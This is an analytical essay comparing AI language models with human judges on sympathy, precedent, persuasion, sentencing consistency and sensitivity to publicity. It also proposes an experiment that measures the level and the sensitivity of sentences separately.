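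In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times and compared its decisions with the judges'. The judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's, with a margin of error of about 27 points, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o was 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction when the precedent supported reversal, but its decisions did not differ significantly between the two men. Ninety-one law students had also followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character.

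The contrast was sharpest when the precedent supported the conviction. The judges then upheld the conviction every time for Vuković but only 40 percent of the time for Horvat, while GPT-4o upheld it in 24 of 25 runs for Vuković and all 25 for Horvat. The human percentages are rough because the 31 judges were split among four versions, with about eight judges for each. Horvat is also a Croat and Vuković a Serb, so the judges may have been reacting partly to nationality. Posner and Saran add that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent.

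GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its written explanations and the judges in 61 percent of theirs, but neither mentioned sympathy. A court that checked draft rulings for emotional language would therefore have missed the judges' preference for Horvat, and could miss a similar preference in an AI system.

### Other models and other instructions

Posner and Saran repeated the appeal with six more models. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it, but four of the additional models could take the whole file. Among these, Llama 4 Scout was harsher on Vuković at both of the randomness settings they tried, and GPT-4.1 was harsher on him at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on Horvat at one setting. Gemini 3 Pro did not treat the two men significantly differently at either setting.

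They suspect that the summaries left out subtle details about the defendants that models with the full file could pick up. Their description of the method makes this doubtful, because those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both in full. It seems more likely that the models themselves differ.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They instructed it to consider sympathy, on the grounds that real judges often do. This produced no significant preference for Horvat but removed the effect of the precedent. They then asked for a decision based on legal realism, the view that judges are influenced by more than formal rules, and GPT-4o still upheld Horvat's conviction every time. When they asked how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in all four versions, so it failed to predict that judges would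 treat the two men differently.

The defendant's character mattered only when the prompt cast GPT-4o as a legal scholar evaluating the trial court. It then agreed significantly more often with the conviction of Horvat, the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran say this made the model more like the judges, but the effect they describe runs in the opposite direction. A few words about the model's role had apparently produced an effect that would have been hard to predict.

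### A car accident and a cap on damages

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested a newer model on a more ordinary case, taken from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Beatrice Parker was severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the whole sum under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

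The judges had to imagine sitting in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. Klerman and Spamann could change the correct answer without changing the injuries by switching the accident and the homes between Kansas and Nebraska. They also made either Parker or Rodgers more sympathetic through details such as whether a person worked as a paramedic or sold drugs.

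In all 200 runs, GPT-5 applied the law that the experiment counted as correct. The judges did so 52 percent of the time, although South Dakota's test is vague enough that some of their other decisions were arguably not wrong.

GPT-5 could get a perfect score by recalling the published study. To check this, Posner and Saran gave it the materials and asked which study they came from. It never named the right one, and several times it attributed the materials to Cass Sunstein.

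The paper reports that sympathy affected neither GPT-5 nor the judges. GPT-5 followed the law in every run, so its measured effect was exactly zero. The result for the judges is much less certain. They were an estimated 21 percentage points more likely to apply the cap when Rodgers, who benefited from it, was the sympathetic party, but the margin of error was about 30 points. The true effect could be zero or larger than the effect in the war crimes case. We therefore cannot tell from the accident case whether GPT-5 is less sensitive to sympathy than judges are.

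The judges seemed to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, though the law called for it in 46 percent. They may have thought it unfair to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under Wyoming's fixed rule and 17 points under South Dakota's looser test. GPT-4o and two Llama 4 models also tended to avoid the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not.

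The table combines the results from both cases.

| Who decides | Followed the law in the accident case | Sympathy effect in the accident case | Sympathy effect in the war crimes case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | None | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | None | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | None | Reversed at one of two settings |
| GPT-4o | 90% | None | None |
| o4-mini | 79% | None | None |
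| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | None | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | None | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | None | Yes, at one of two settings |
| Federal judges | 52% | Unclear | Yes |

GPT-4.1 applied the law of the parties' home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming, so its score is less random than it looks.

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed the law least in the accident case, and they were also the only models that treated Vuković harshly, as the judges did. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but irrelevant details may well have more influence on a model that applies the relevant rule badly.

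### The order of the evidence and the skill of the lawyer

Both of these cases had settled facts, so they cannot show how a model weighs conflicting evidence. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases with evidence for and against the defendant. The researchers changed the order of the evidence and sometimes required a judgment of guilt partway through. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's conclusions. Making an interim judgment also affected them, though not in the way it affects people's. Both effects were weaker in GPT-5.2, and better prompts did not reliably remove them from either model.

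If a language model gives a hostile newspaper clipping more weight at the front of a case file than at the back, whoever assembles the file can influence the outcome just by reordering the documents.

Lawyers also influence what a model reads, and the better ones can change its decisions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each, which suggested that the case had no obviously correct answer. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments covering both sides of every case. The researchers then gave arguments by two different advocates to 20 AI judges. The judges ranged from small open models to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and some were the same model with more or less reasoning.

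Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would win about half the time if advocacy made no difference. With every AI judge, the better advocate won more often, typically between 58 and 71 percent of the time. In the most unequal pairs, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

In one version of the experiment, the advocates also received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If the weaker advocates were losing because they had missed good points, the summary should have helped them, but it changed the win rates only slightly. Suttle and Lillis had reasoned that such a result would suggest that the difference came from how the advocates presented their arguments.

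A low win rate for the better advocate may mean that the AI judge has reached its own firm view of the law, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts* (2026), a summary by an Irish public interest law group, reports that some small models seemed hard to persuade because they evaluated arguments badly. Larger models were generally somewhat less persuadable, but none was immune.

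These results suggest that public anger could influence a model indirectly, through a lawyer's arguments. Without mentioning that the public is furious about burglaries, a lawyer could argue that a rise in burglaries makes deterrence more important. A model that disregards public anger could still accept that argument. The results do not prove that the models are too easy to persuade, because judges are supposed to respond to good arguments, and human judges might favor the better advocate just as often.

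### Defendants who speak to simulated jurors

Criminal defendants can appeal to a jury's emotions themselves. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 500 disputed criminal cases, which a practicing lawyer reviewed. Twenty models then played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics. They made 432,000 decisions, with and without a courtroom statement in which the defendant asked for sympathy, justified the conduct or expressed remorse.

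Depending on the model, between 68 and 86 percent of verdicts stayed the same after the statement. On average, 15 of the 20 models became harsher. On Wu's severity scale, which runs from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the worst crimes, the average change ranged from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. GPT-5.5 became 0.11 points harsher. Some of the simulated jurors' explanations treated an expression of regret as an admission of guilt.

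More emotional or more remorseful statements helped defendants with some models and hurt them with others. The fit between the politics the prompt assigned to the juror and the defendant's background was a better predictor. A statement usually helped more when the two matched, and a mismatch could make the verdict harsher.

Some of the changed verdicts are probably random. GPT-5.4 became more lenient after about 8 percent of statements and harsher after about 9 percent, as might happen if the statements had no effect and the model sometimes changed its answer between runs. In the war crimes case, 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions came out differently when Posner and Saran later repeated the runs with the same settings.

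The description of the decision-maker in the prompt affected which factors influenced the decision, as it did when GPT-4o was given the role of a legal scholar. Courts are unlikely to tell an AI system to decide like a conservative father of three, but a prompt that describes a judge who listens to the community might make a model more sensitive to public anger, even if the person who wrote it meant only to make the rulings sound humane.

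### Why a model may ignore sympathy and still follow the public

GPT-5 followed the law in every run, however sympathetic the parties were, while the five models in the Chinese experiment awarded more money after being shown public opinion. The simplest explanation is that the models differed, since Posner and Saran tested none of the five in either of their experiments.

Another possible reason is where the information appeared in the prompt. In the accident case, sympathetic details were scattered among the facts. In the labor cases, the opinion data appeared prominently in a prompt that asked for an award, which may have worked as a hint to use them. However, in another version of the accident case, Posner and Saran directly told GPT-5 to consider sympathy, and it still followed the law every time.

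How much choice the law leaves is probably more important. Suppose we could score the legal case for upholding a conviction from 0 to 100, and a model upholds the conviction whenever the score is above 50. If sympathy lowers the score by 10 points, a conviction that started at 90 is still upheld, and the experiment finds no effect. A conviction that started at 55 is overturned. When the model has to choose a sum of money, there is no such threshold, so even a small influence can change the answer.

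Gemini 3 Pro fits this explanation well. It followed the law in every run of the accident case and made no significant distinction between Horvat and Vuković. But when it decided appeals that had divided real judges, the better advocate won about 61 percent of the time, and 66 to 73 percent of the time when the advocates were most unequal.

Many real disputes may be more like those appeals than like the accident case. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal questions, even with randomness set to its minimum. When a case is that evenly balanced, very little pressure could change the result.

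In an April 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that AI learns the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out the judges' other motives. This could explain why most models ignored sympathy, since judges rarely admit that it influences them. But judges do openly discuss harm to the community and, as in Isabel Pantoja's case, deterrence. A model that has learned only the reasons judges give in public could still respond to public anger if it were presented as a concern about harm or deterrence.

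### Pretrial publicity and punitive damages

None of these experiments gave a model hostile news coverage of the defendant before a trial, and none asked a model to set punitive damages. The accident case is a poor guide to how a model would behave in either situation. A newspaper article may report a confession or a previous conviction, which is relevant to guilt, unlike a sick aunt or a large inheritance. A model that ignores the aunt's illness could still use the confession, even if the court has excluded it.

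Models' dollar awards for punitive damages varied widely in Liu's tests, so a single run would reveal little about the effect of news coverage. Researchers could still detect an effect by running the same case hundreds of times with the coverage and hundreds of times without it, which nobody can do with a real jury.

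## Whether human judges are a good standard of comparison

Suppose researchers ran one model hundreds of times with and without hostile news coverage, and found that the coverage added two months to its sentences. To decide whether two months is a lot, they would usually compare the model with human judges, whose decisions serve as the human baseline.

Such comparisons lead naturally to the argument that an AI system is fit to judge if it matches or beats human judges on the same cases. This argument doesn't require anyone to say what a perfect judge would do, but the result of the comparison depends on which people the researchers chose, how they tested them, what they counted as a right answer, and how mistakes add up over thousands of cases. Public pressure complicates all of these, because it may already have changed the human decisions.

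### One model, several verdicts on it

The model gives every burglar 63 months because it learned from judges whose sentences rise from 60 to 66 months between elections. Compared with those judges, it looks too harsh early in their terms, too lenient just before an election, and exactly right on average. A company selling the model could truthfully report whichever result it preferred.

Comparing the model with judges from another system would give different results again. Appointed judges may have no electoral cycle, and elected judges differ among themselves. Boston and Silveira cite Taylor's finding that trial judges who face retention or nonpartisan elections are slightly more punitive than those who face partisan ones. A model that gives the same sentences everywhere could therefore be harsher than the judges in one state and more lenient than those in another.

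Posner and Saran complain that many studies of AI and law compare language models with research assistants or students, which shows little about how the models compare with experienced professionals. In their own war crimes experiment, GPT-4o decided more like the law students than like the federal judges. If the standard is following the law, the students did better than the judges. Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School.

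The right people to compare an AI with also depend on the job. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with human mental abilities, recommends a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. That would be a reasonable baseline for a system that replaces jurors, but a poor one for a system that sets bail, because in most courts the people who set bail have legal training and years of practice.

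### An hour to read 200,000 words

Even with the right people, the way researchers test them can decide whether they do better than AI. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 AI models on the same 960 questions about pictures, a task unrelated to law. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 67 percent right, and 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted, they got 81 percent right, and only six models beat them.

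Readers could not detect such a difference from most published comparisons. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind and found that about half had no human baseline. Another 28 percent gave a human score but not the number of people tested, and only one report mentioned a time limit.

The judges in the war crimes experiment also had only an hour to decide. They had links to a trial judgment of roughly 164,000 words and a precedent of about 37,000. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 15,000 words in an hour, which is not enough to finish either document. GPT-4o had no deadline but saw only summaries of both.

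Haste may explain some of the judges' odd results. Three of the 31 voted to reverse the conviction but gave reasons suggesting that they meant to uphold it. GPT-4o made no such mistake in 100 runs. Posner and Saran doubt that this difference means much, given the time limit and the small number of judges. With so few judges, three mistaken votes could also change the estimated effects of precedent and sympathy.

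The deadline probably made the judges look worse than they are. Other features of an experiment may make them look better, and these matter more when studying the effects of publicity. When a judge decides an invented case, no opponent can use the decision in an advertisement, no reporter will write about it, and nobody will leave prison early and commit a crime. The laboratory therefore removes most of the threat to a judge's career, and that threat best explains the electoral cycles in sentencing. A model that matched judges in the laboratory could be much less sensitive to public pressure than judges in office, and the experiment would not show this.

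*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment, offers a way to think about the gap. A risk tool predicts from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge has those facts but is also influenced by things nobody recorded. Some of these are informative, such as signs of real remorse, and others are noise, such as the judge's own tiredness. A case on paper removes both. Whether that helps or hurts judges depends on how much of what they notice in court is useful. This probably varies from judge to judge, as it did among the bail judges who did better or worse than the algorithm.

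Studies of real decisions include the influence of voters, reporters and unrecorded facts, but they cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between algorithms and people are difficult and have given mixed results. They also point out that a tool can predict better than judges without improving the decisions of judges who use it, since judges may ignore its advice or override it in the wrong cases.

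### 123 retired judges and their average

After a defendant is released on bail, evaluators can check whether they returned to court. No similar outcome shows whether a prison sentence was right, so evaluators often compare it with what judges do on average.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon (2026) gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', and all the models were closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically were. Gazal Ayal and colleagues accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they call the average a conservative benchmark. They argue that a model that beats judges by this standard is closer to any plausible correct answer, and conclude that properly prompted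 models can sentence more accurately than judges.

The finding about consistency is valuable in itself, because a defendant's sentence should not depend much on which judge hears the case. The claim about accuracy is much weaker, because a model can do better in this comparison just by being consistent.

Suppose the judges' sentences for one crime follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 60 months and a standard deviation of 15. For any normal distribution,

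average distance from the mean = √(2/π) × standard deviation ≈ 0.8 × standard deviation

so the judges are on average 12 months away from their own mean. Now take a model that always gives 67.5 months, half a standard deviation too harsh by the judges' standard. It is 7.5 months away every time, so it beats the judges' average easily. It is also closer to the mean than 62 percent of the individual judges. The model could give 72 months to everybody and still tie with the judges, although only about a fifth of them would be that harsh. Real sentences bunch at round numbers and include a few very long ones, so the factor of 0.8 is approximate, but the same thing happens with any wide spread of sentences.

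A sentence closer to the judges' mean is not necessarily closer to the correct sentence, either. The table compares the same judges and the same 67.5-month model under three assumptions about the correct sentence.

| Correct sentence | Judges' average error | Model's error | Who is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 months | 14.5 months | 17.5 months | Judges |
| 60 months | 12 months | 7.5 months | Model |
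| 70 months | 14.5 months | 2.5 months | Model |

In this example, the model does worse than the average judge if the correct sentence is below about 55 months. That threshold is five months below the judges' mean, well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

Gazal Ayal and colleagues' reasoning does work for a model that exactly matches the judges' mean. Whatever the correct sentence is, the mean is never further from it than the judges are on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. But a model that is only near the mean has no such guarantee. And if every judge errs in the same direction, no errors cancel out, and even the exact mean is no closer to the correct sentence than the judges are on average.

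Public pressure can push judges in the same direction. Boston and Silveira cite research that links the growth of incarceration over the last half century to a more punitive public. If that change in opinion raised sentences everywhere, it also raised the average, and a model that matched the average would count as perfectly accurate. Retired judges no longer face elections or promotion decisions, which may make them a better standard than judges who are campaigning, but they learned what a normal sentence looks like while on the bench, so their judgments may still reflect that pressure.

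The prompts also matter, because some of the models received few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. Burnell and colleagues advise giving people the same examples, instructions and tools as the AI system. If the examples include sentences from past cases, they show a model the usual sentence for a crime, much as comparison cases gave mock jurors a reference point for damages. Judges who saw the same examples might also agree with one another more.

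Some of the judges' disagreement may reflect different views of what a sentence is for, rather than error. The mathematics magazine Plus describes an English offender who received a three-year community order with mental health treatment, which the Court of Appeal replaced with five years in prison. The two courts had different aims for the sentence, so they also disagreed about what was proportionate. Averaging a treatment order and a prison term would give a sentence that neither court wanted.

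### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

A steady model also errs differently from a group of judges, and the usual scores don't show the difference. Suppose the correct sentence is 60 months, and 100 burglars are sentenced by 100 different judges with the same spread as before. Some sentences would be too long and others too short, so the errors would partly cancel, and the total would typically be within about 150 months of the correct 6,000. The model gives each burglar an extra 7.5 months, or 750 months in all. Its typical error for one person is smaller than the judges', but its error for the whole prison system is several times larger.

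Neither total shows whether the judges or the model is better. A burglar who gets two extra years from a harsh judge is not helped by someone else getting two years too few, so he might prefer the model. The model's small, constant error could matter more to a state deciding how many people to imprison, because the judges' errors cancel out across cases.

Posner and Saran warn that 100 runs of GPT-4o are not comparable to a sample of 31 judges, because judges differ in experience and outlook while the runs differ only by chance. A hundred runs are more like one judge answering the same question a hundred times. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) reports that GPT-4o beat the average person on a test of recognizing emotions, but the pooled answers of many people beat the pooled answers of many runs. People's mistakes differed enough for pooling to correct them, but the model's apparently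 did not.

Using several different models may help less than hoped. In *Comparing AI and Human judges*, Gazal-Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2026) found that the sentences language models chose were consistent both between models and between runs of the same model. In *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a pilot study of 150 cases, the recommendations of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini consistently favoured rehabilitation more than human decisions did, so a panel of the three would probably lean the same way.

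The parole study calls the models' leniency a bias, which assumes that the human decisions were right. But anyone who releases a prisoner risks the same visible mistake as a bail judge. If fear of headlines made the human decisions too cautious, an unbiased system would look too lenient by comparison. The data cannot show whether the models were too lenient or the people too strict.

The study's agreement rates, between 56 and 68 percent, are also hard to interpret because the two sides would agree 50 percent of the time if each granted parole at random in half the cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this problem in 21 language models that graded text, not court cases. Correcting for chance lowered their apparent agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points. Models that gave the same grade on a repeat test often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position, so their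 consistency was weak evidence that their grades were right.

Steady biases can also concern the people being judged. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* describes research which found that AI systems judged people more systematically than human participants did, but that a person's age or religion alone could change how much money the systems decided to lend or donate. A widely used model repeats such a bias wherever it is used, whereas one official's bias is limited to that official's cases.

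A court can, however, correct a repeated error in every case at once. If it learned that its model was 7.5 months too harsh, it could subtract 7.5 months from every sentence, whereas no single correction would work for 100 judges who err in different directions. But the court has to notice the error first. When two judges sentence similar burglars to 40 and 80 months, lawyers can see that something is wrong and appeal, but they would have no such reason for suspicion if both sentences were 67.5 months.

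Publicity weakens the contrast between judges and models because it can give many judges the same error at the same time. In Washington, all trial judges face election at the same time. If an approaching vote there adds six months to every burglar's sentence, 100 burglars get 600 extra months, even if 100 different judges sentence them. Pennsylvania's staggered terms keep the increases from peaking together, but the errors still all lengthen sentences, so they mostly don't cancel out as independent errors would.

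### When responding to the public might be right

All of this treats the publicity effect as a mistake, but many American states elect their judges so that they will pay attention to the public. Someone who believes in that system could see a model that ignores voters as defective.

The argument for accountability starts from the discretion that the law leaves to judges. Boston and Silveira give the example of a North Carolina defendant with no criminal record, convicted of assault with a deadly weapon with intent to kill. The judge can choose probation or a prison term with a minimum anywhere from 15 to 31 months. The sentencing grid doesn't determine which is right, so the judge has to use somebody's values to decide. It isn't obvious that the judge's own values are more legitimate than those of the people who live with the result.

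North Carolina moved to local judicial elections in 1996 amid this kind of debate. Boston and Silveira report that policymakers seem to have wanted a stronger connection between judges and voters. According to one policy memo, the old elections had given voters no real issues and no real reason to remove a sitting judge. Judges in some districts then moved towards their voters' preferences, as supporters of accountability would want.

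This is a good argument for letting voters influence the level of sentences, but not for letting sentences vary with the electoral cycle. A county's voters do not regularly become harsher over four years and then revert after the election. If they want 66 months for a burglary, judges who give 60 early in their terms are ignoring them, and if they want 60, judges who give 66 before an election are overreacting. Either way, the sentence should not depend on how close the election is. The same applies to the French defendants who received longer sentences after an evening of crime news, since public values had presumably not changed overnight.

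Accountability also requires voters to know what judges are doing, and it is doubtful that they do if they hear mostly about leniency. A model trained on elected judges' decisions would be even less accountable. It could reproduce the effects of the judges' fear of voters, but voters could not remove it from office. They could at most punish the officials who bought it, if they knew who those officials were.

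A second defense of human judges concerns equity, which here means departing from a rule when following it would be unjust in a particular case. Lawyers often discuss this through Lon Fuller's 1949 article *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*. Explorers trapped in a cave throw dice to choose one of their group, then kill and eat him to survive. After their rescue they are tried for murder, and five fictional judges disagree about whether the law requires their execution. If legal realists are right that judges should sometimes look beyond formal rules, a model that always follows the rule does only part of a judge's job.

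Models may be capable of a wider range of approaches than their default answers suggest. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o Fuller's article and asked how each of the five judges would decide the war crimes appeal, they found its predictions reasonable, although its descriptions of some of the judges' philosophies were shaky. But a model that can describe an approach may not use it, and GPT-4o did not start favoring the sympathetic defendant when they told it to consider sympathy. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) studied the conflict between rules and justice directly, comparing three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions.

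Equity justifies much less response to publicity than it may seem to, because it allows a judge to treat unusual facts differently, and headlines do not change the facts of a case. A burglar who stole to feed his children may deserve a shorter sentence than one who stole for fun, but neither deserves a longer sentence because burglaries were on the front page that week.

A harder example is Justice Handy in Fuller's story, who would acquit the starving explorers partly because a newspaper poll found that about 90 percent of the public wanted them pardoned or given a token punishment. Many readers will agree with the public, but a judge who may acquit because of a poll may also convict because of one. The public could want harsh punishment for the next defendant, even one who did nothing worse than others whom the newspapers ignored.

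The case against responding is that courts should give roughly the same punishment to people who did the same thing, and that people should be able to know in advance what the law will do to them. This matters especially for publicity, because a defendant has no control over the news or the date of an election.

It is less helpful for deciding which cases are alike. As Plus points out, courts usually treat intoxication as a reason for a harsher sentence, but it can also reduce an offender's responsibility. A system would be consistent whether it always added three months for drunkenness or always subtracted them. A study group called Maths for Justice found no ready way to express fairness in a form an algorithm could use.

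### Public values before the case, not during it

One way to reconcile these arguments is to let the public influence the rules but not individual cases. If voters think sentences for burglary are too short, the legislature or a sentencing commission can raise the range from, say, 60 months to 66. The new range applies to every burglar, whether or not his case is in the news and whichever judge he gets. In the earlier equation, public opinion would change the level, and sensitivity would stay at zero.

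Legislation also has to happen in the open. Opponents can argue against a bill, researchers can estimate how many extra years of prison it will cause, and defendants can look up the sentencing range before deciding whether to plead guilty. None of this is possible when a judge silently adds six months to a sentence shortly before an election. AI makes such openness more important, because whoever sets a system's threshold or writes its prompt can change thousands of decisions without a vote. When ICE changed its software so that it could no longer recommend release, the effect resembled a new policy, but no legislature had debated it.

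One objection is that legislators are even more exposed to public anger than judges are. In North Carolina, Iryna's Law made release harder for defendants with no connection to the killing that prompted it. A legislature that reacts to headlines can turn a short-lived publicity effect into a permanent increase in severity. Defendants who serve several extra months are no better off because the time came from a law passed in anger rather than from an angry judge. The law at least applies to everyone alike and is on record, so a later legislature can reconsider it.

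Rules cannot cover every case, and a legislature that tried to remove all discretion would also remove equity. North Carolina's sentencing grid lets judges choose between probation and prison for a serious assault, presumably because such assaults vary so much. A human or an AI system will therefore have to exercise some judgment. Posner said that when a case could go either way, he wants a human to "flip the coin", so that people can argue about the decision.

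On balance, the case for letting the public influence the general severity of sentences is strong, but the case for letting publicity change individual sentences is weak, even for someone who favors elected judges. An AI adjudicator's sensitivity to publicity should therefore be close to zero rather than match that of human judges. The right standard for general severity is what the law prescribes and its makers have openly chosen, so human averages are useful evidence but not decisive.

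### The same cases with and without the headlines

A better test would give the same cases to judges and to AI systems, change only the publicity, and report level and sensitivity separately. Each case file would have two versions, one with a few hostile news stories and one without. Half of the files in each version would also include a neutral statement of any relevant information in the stories, such as the number of burglaries in the county. If the stories still lengthened sentences when the file already contained that information, something other than the information would have to be the cause.

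Software for running such tests already exists in other fields. *CogGym* (2026) converts a psychology experiment into a standard format and presents it to people as a web page and to models as a prompt, with the same instructions and response options. It can also repeat the human experiment with new participants to check that the conversion has not changed the result. Kang and colleagues prepared 96 versions of their experiment so that each question appeared under every condition. A court experiment could do the same so that some judges see each case with the headlines, others see it without them, and no judge sees a case twice.

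The experiment would need more judges than most past experiments, but not an impossible number. If sentences for the same crime have a standard deviation of 15 months, an experiment needs roughly 390 decisions with media coverage and 390 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-month effect. Forty judges who each decided 20 short cases would supply 800 decisions. Every judge would see some files with coverage and some without, so a generally harsh judge would not distort the comparison.

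Invented results show why the test should report two numbers instead of one:

| Who decides | Level (months) | Sensitivity (months) | Average over both versions (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 60 | 4 | 62 |
| Model A | 60 | 8 | 64 |
| Model B | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Judges who see Model B's draft | 65 | 1 | 65.5 |

Model A's average is closest to that of judges working alone, so it would rank first on a single score. But headlines affect it twice as strongly as they affect those judges. Headlines have no effect on Model B, but it is eight months harsher in a quiet week, which its makers might be able to correct with a better prompt. The last row matters most for courts that use AI only for drafts, because it shows what judges do with the advice. In this example, the draft removes most of the publicity effect but also makes judges harsher in every case.

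Current guidance on AI evaluation covers some of what such a test needs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to use validated and statistically robust human baselines and to test systems under conditions close to real use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for reports to state how many people were in the baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI system's. If those people are judges, the report should also state how they keep their seats, when they next face voters, and what was in the news when they took part.

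But this guidance is mainly about what AI systems can do, where a higher score is usually better. The International Network explicitly leaves out tests of how systems tend to behave, and Burnell and colleagues treat such tendencies as a separate subject. Sensitivity to publicity is a tendency. A model may be able to ignore a newspaper story when an evaluator tells it to, but still respond to one in a case file when nobody has mentioned the story. Evaluators should therefore use the prompt the court would use, not the one that produces the model's best performance.

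No experiment can put a judge's career at risk, so the judges' measured sensitivity would probably be lower than it is in office. Researchers could reduce this problem by recruiting serving judges at different stages of their terms, in a state like Pennsylvania. They could also tell a random half of the judges that their decisions will be published under their names. The difference between the two halves would at least roughly measure how much of the human publicity effect disappears when decisions are not published.
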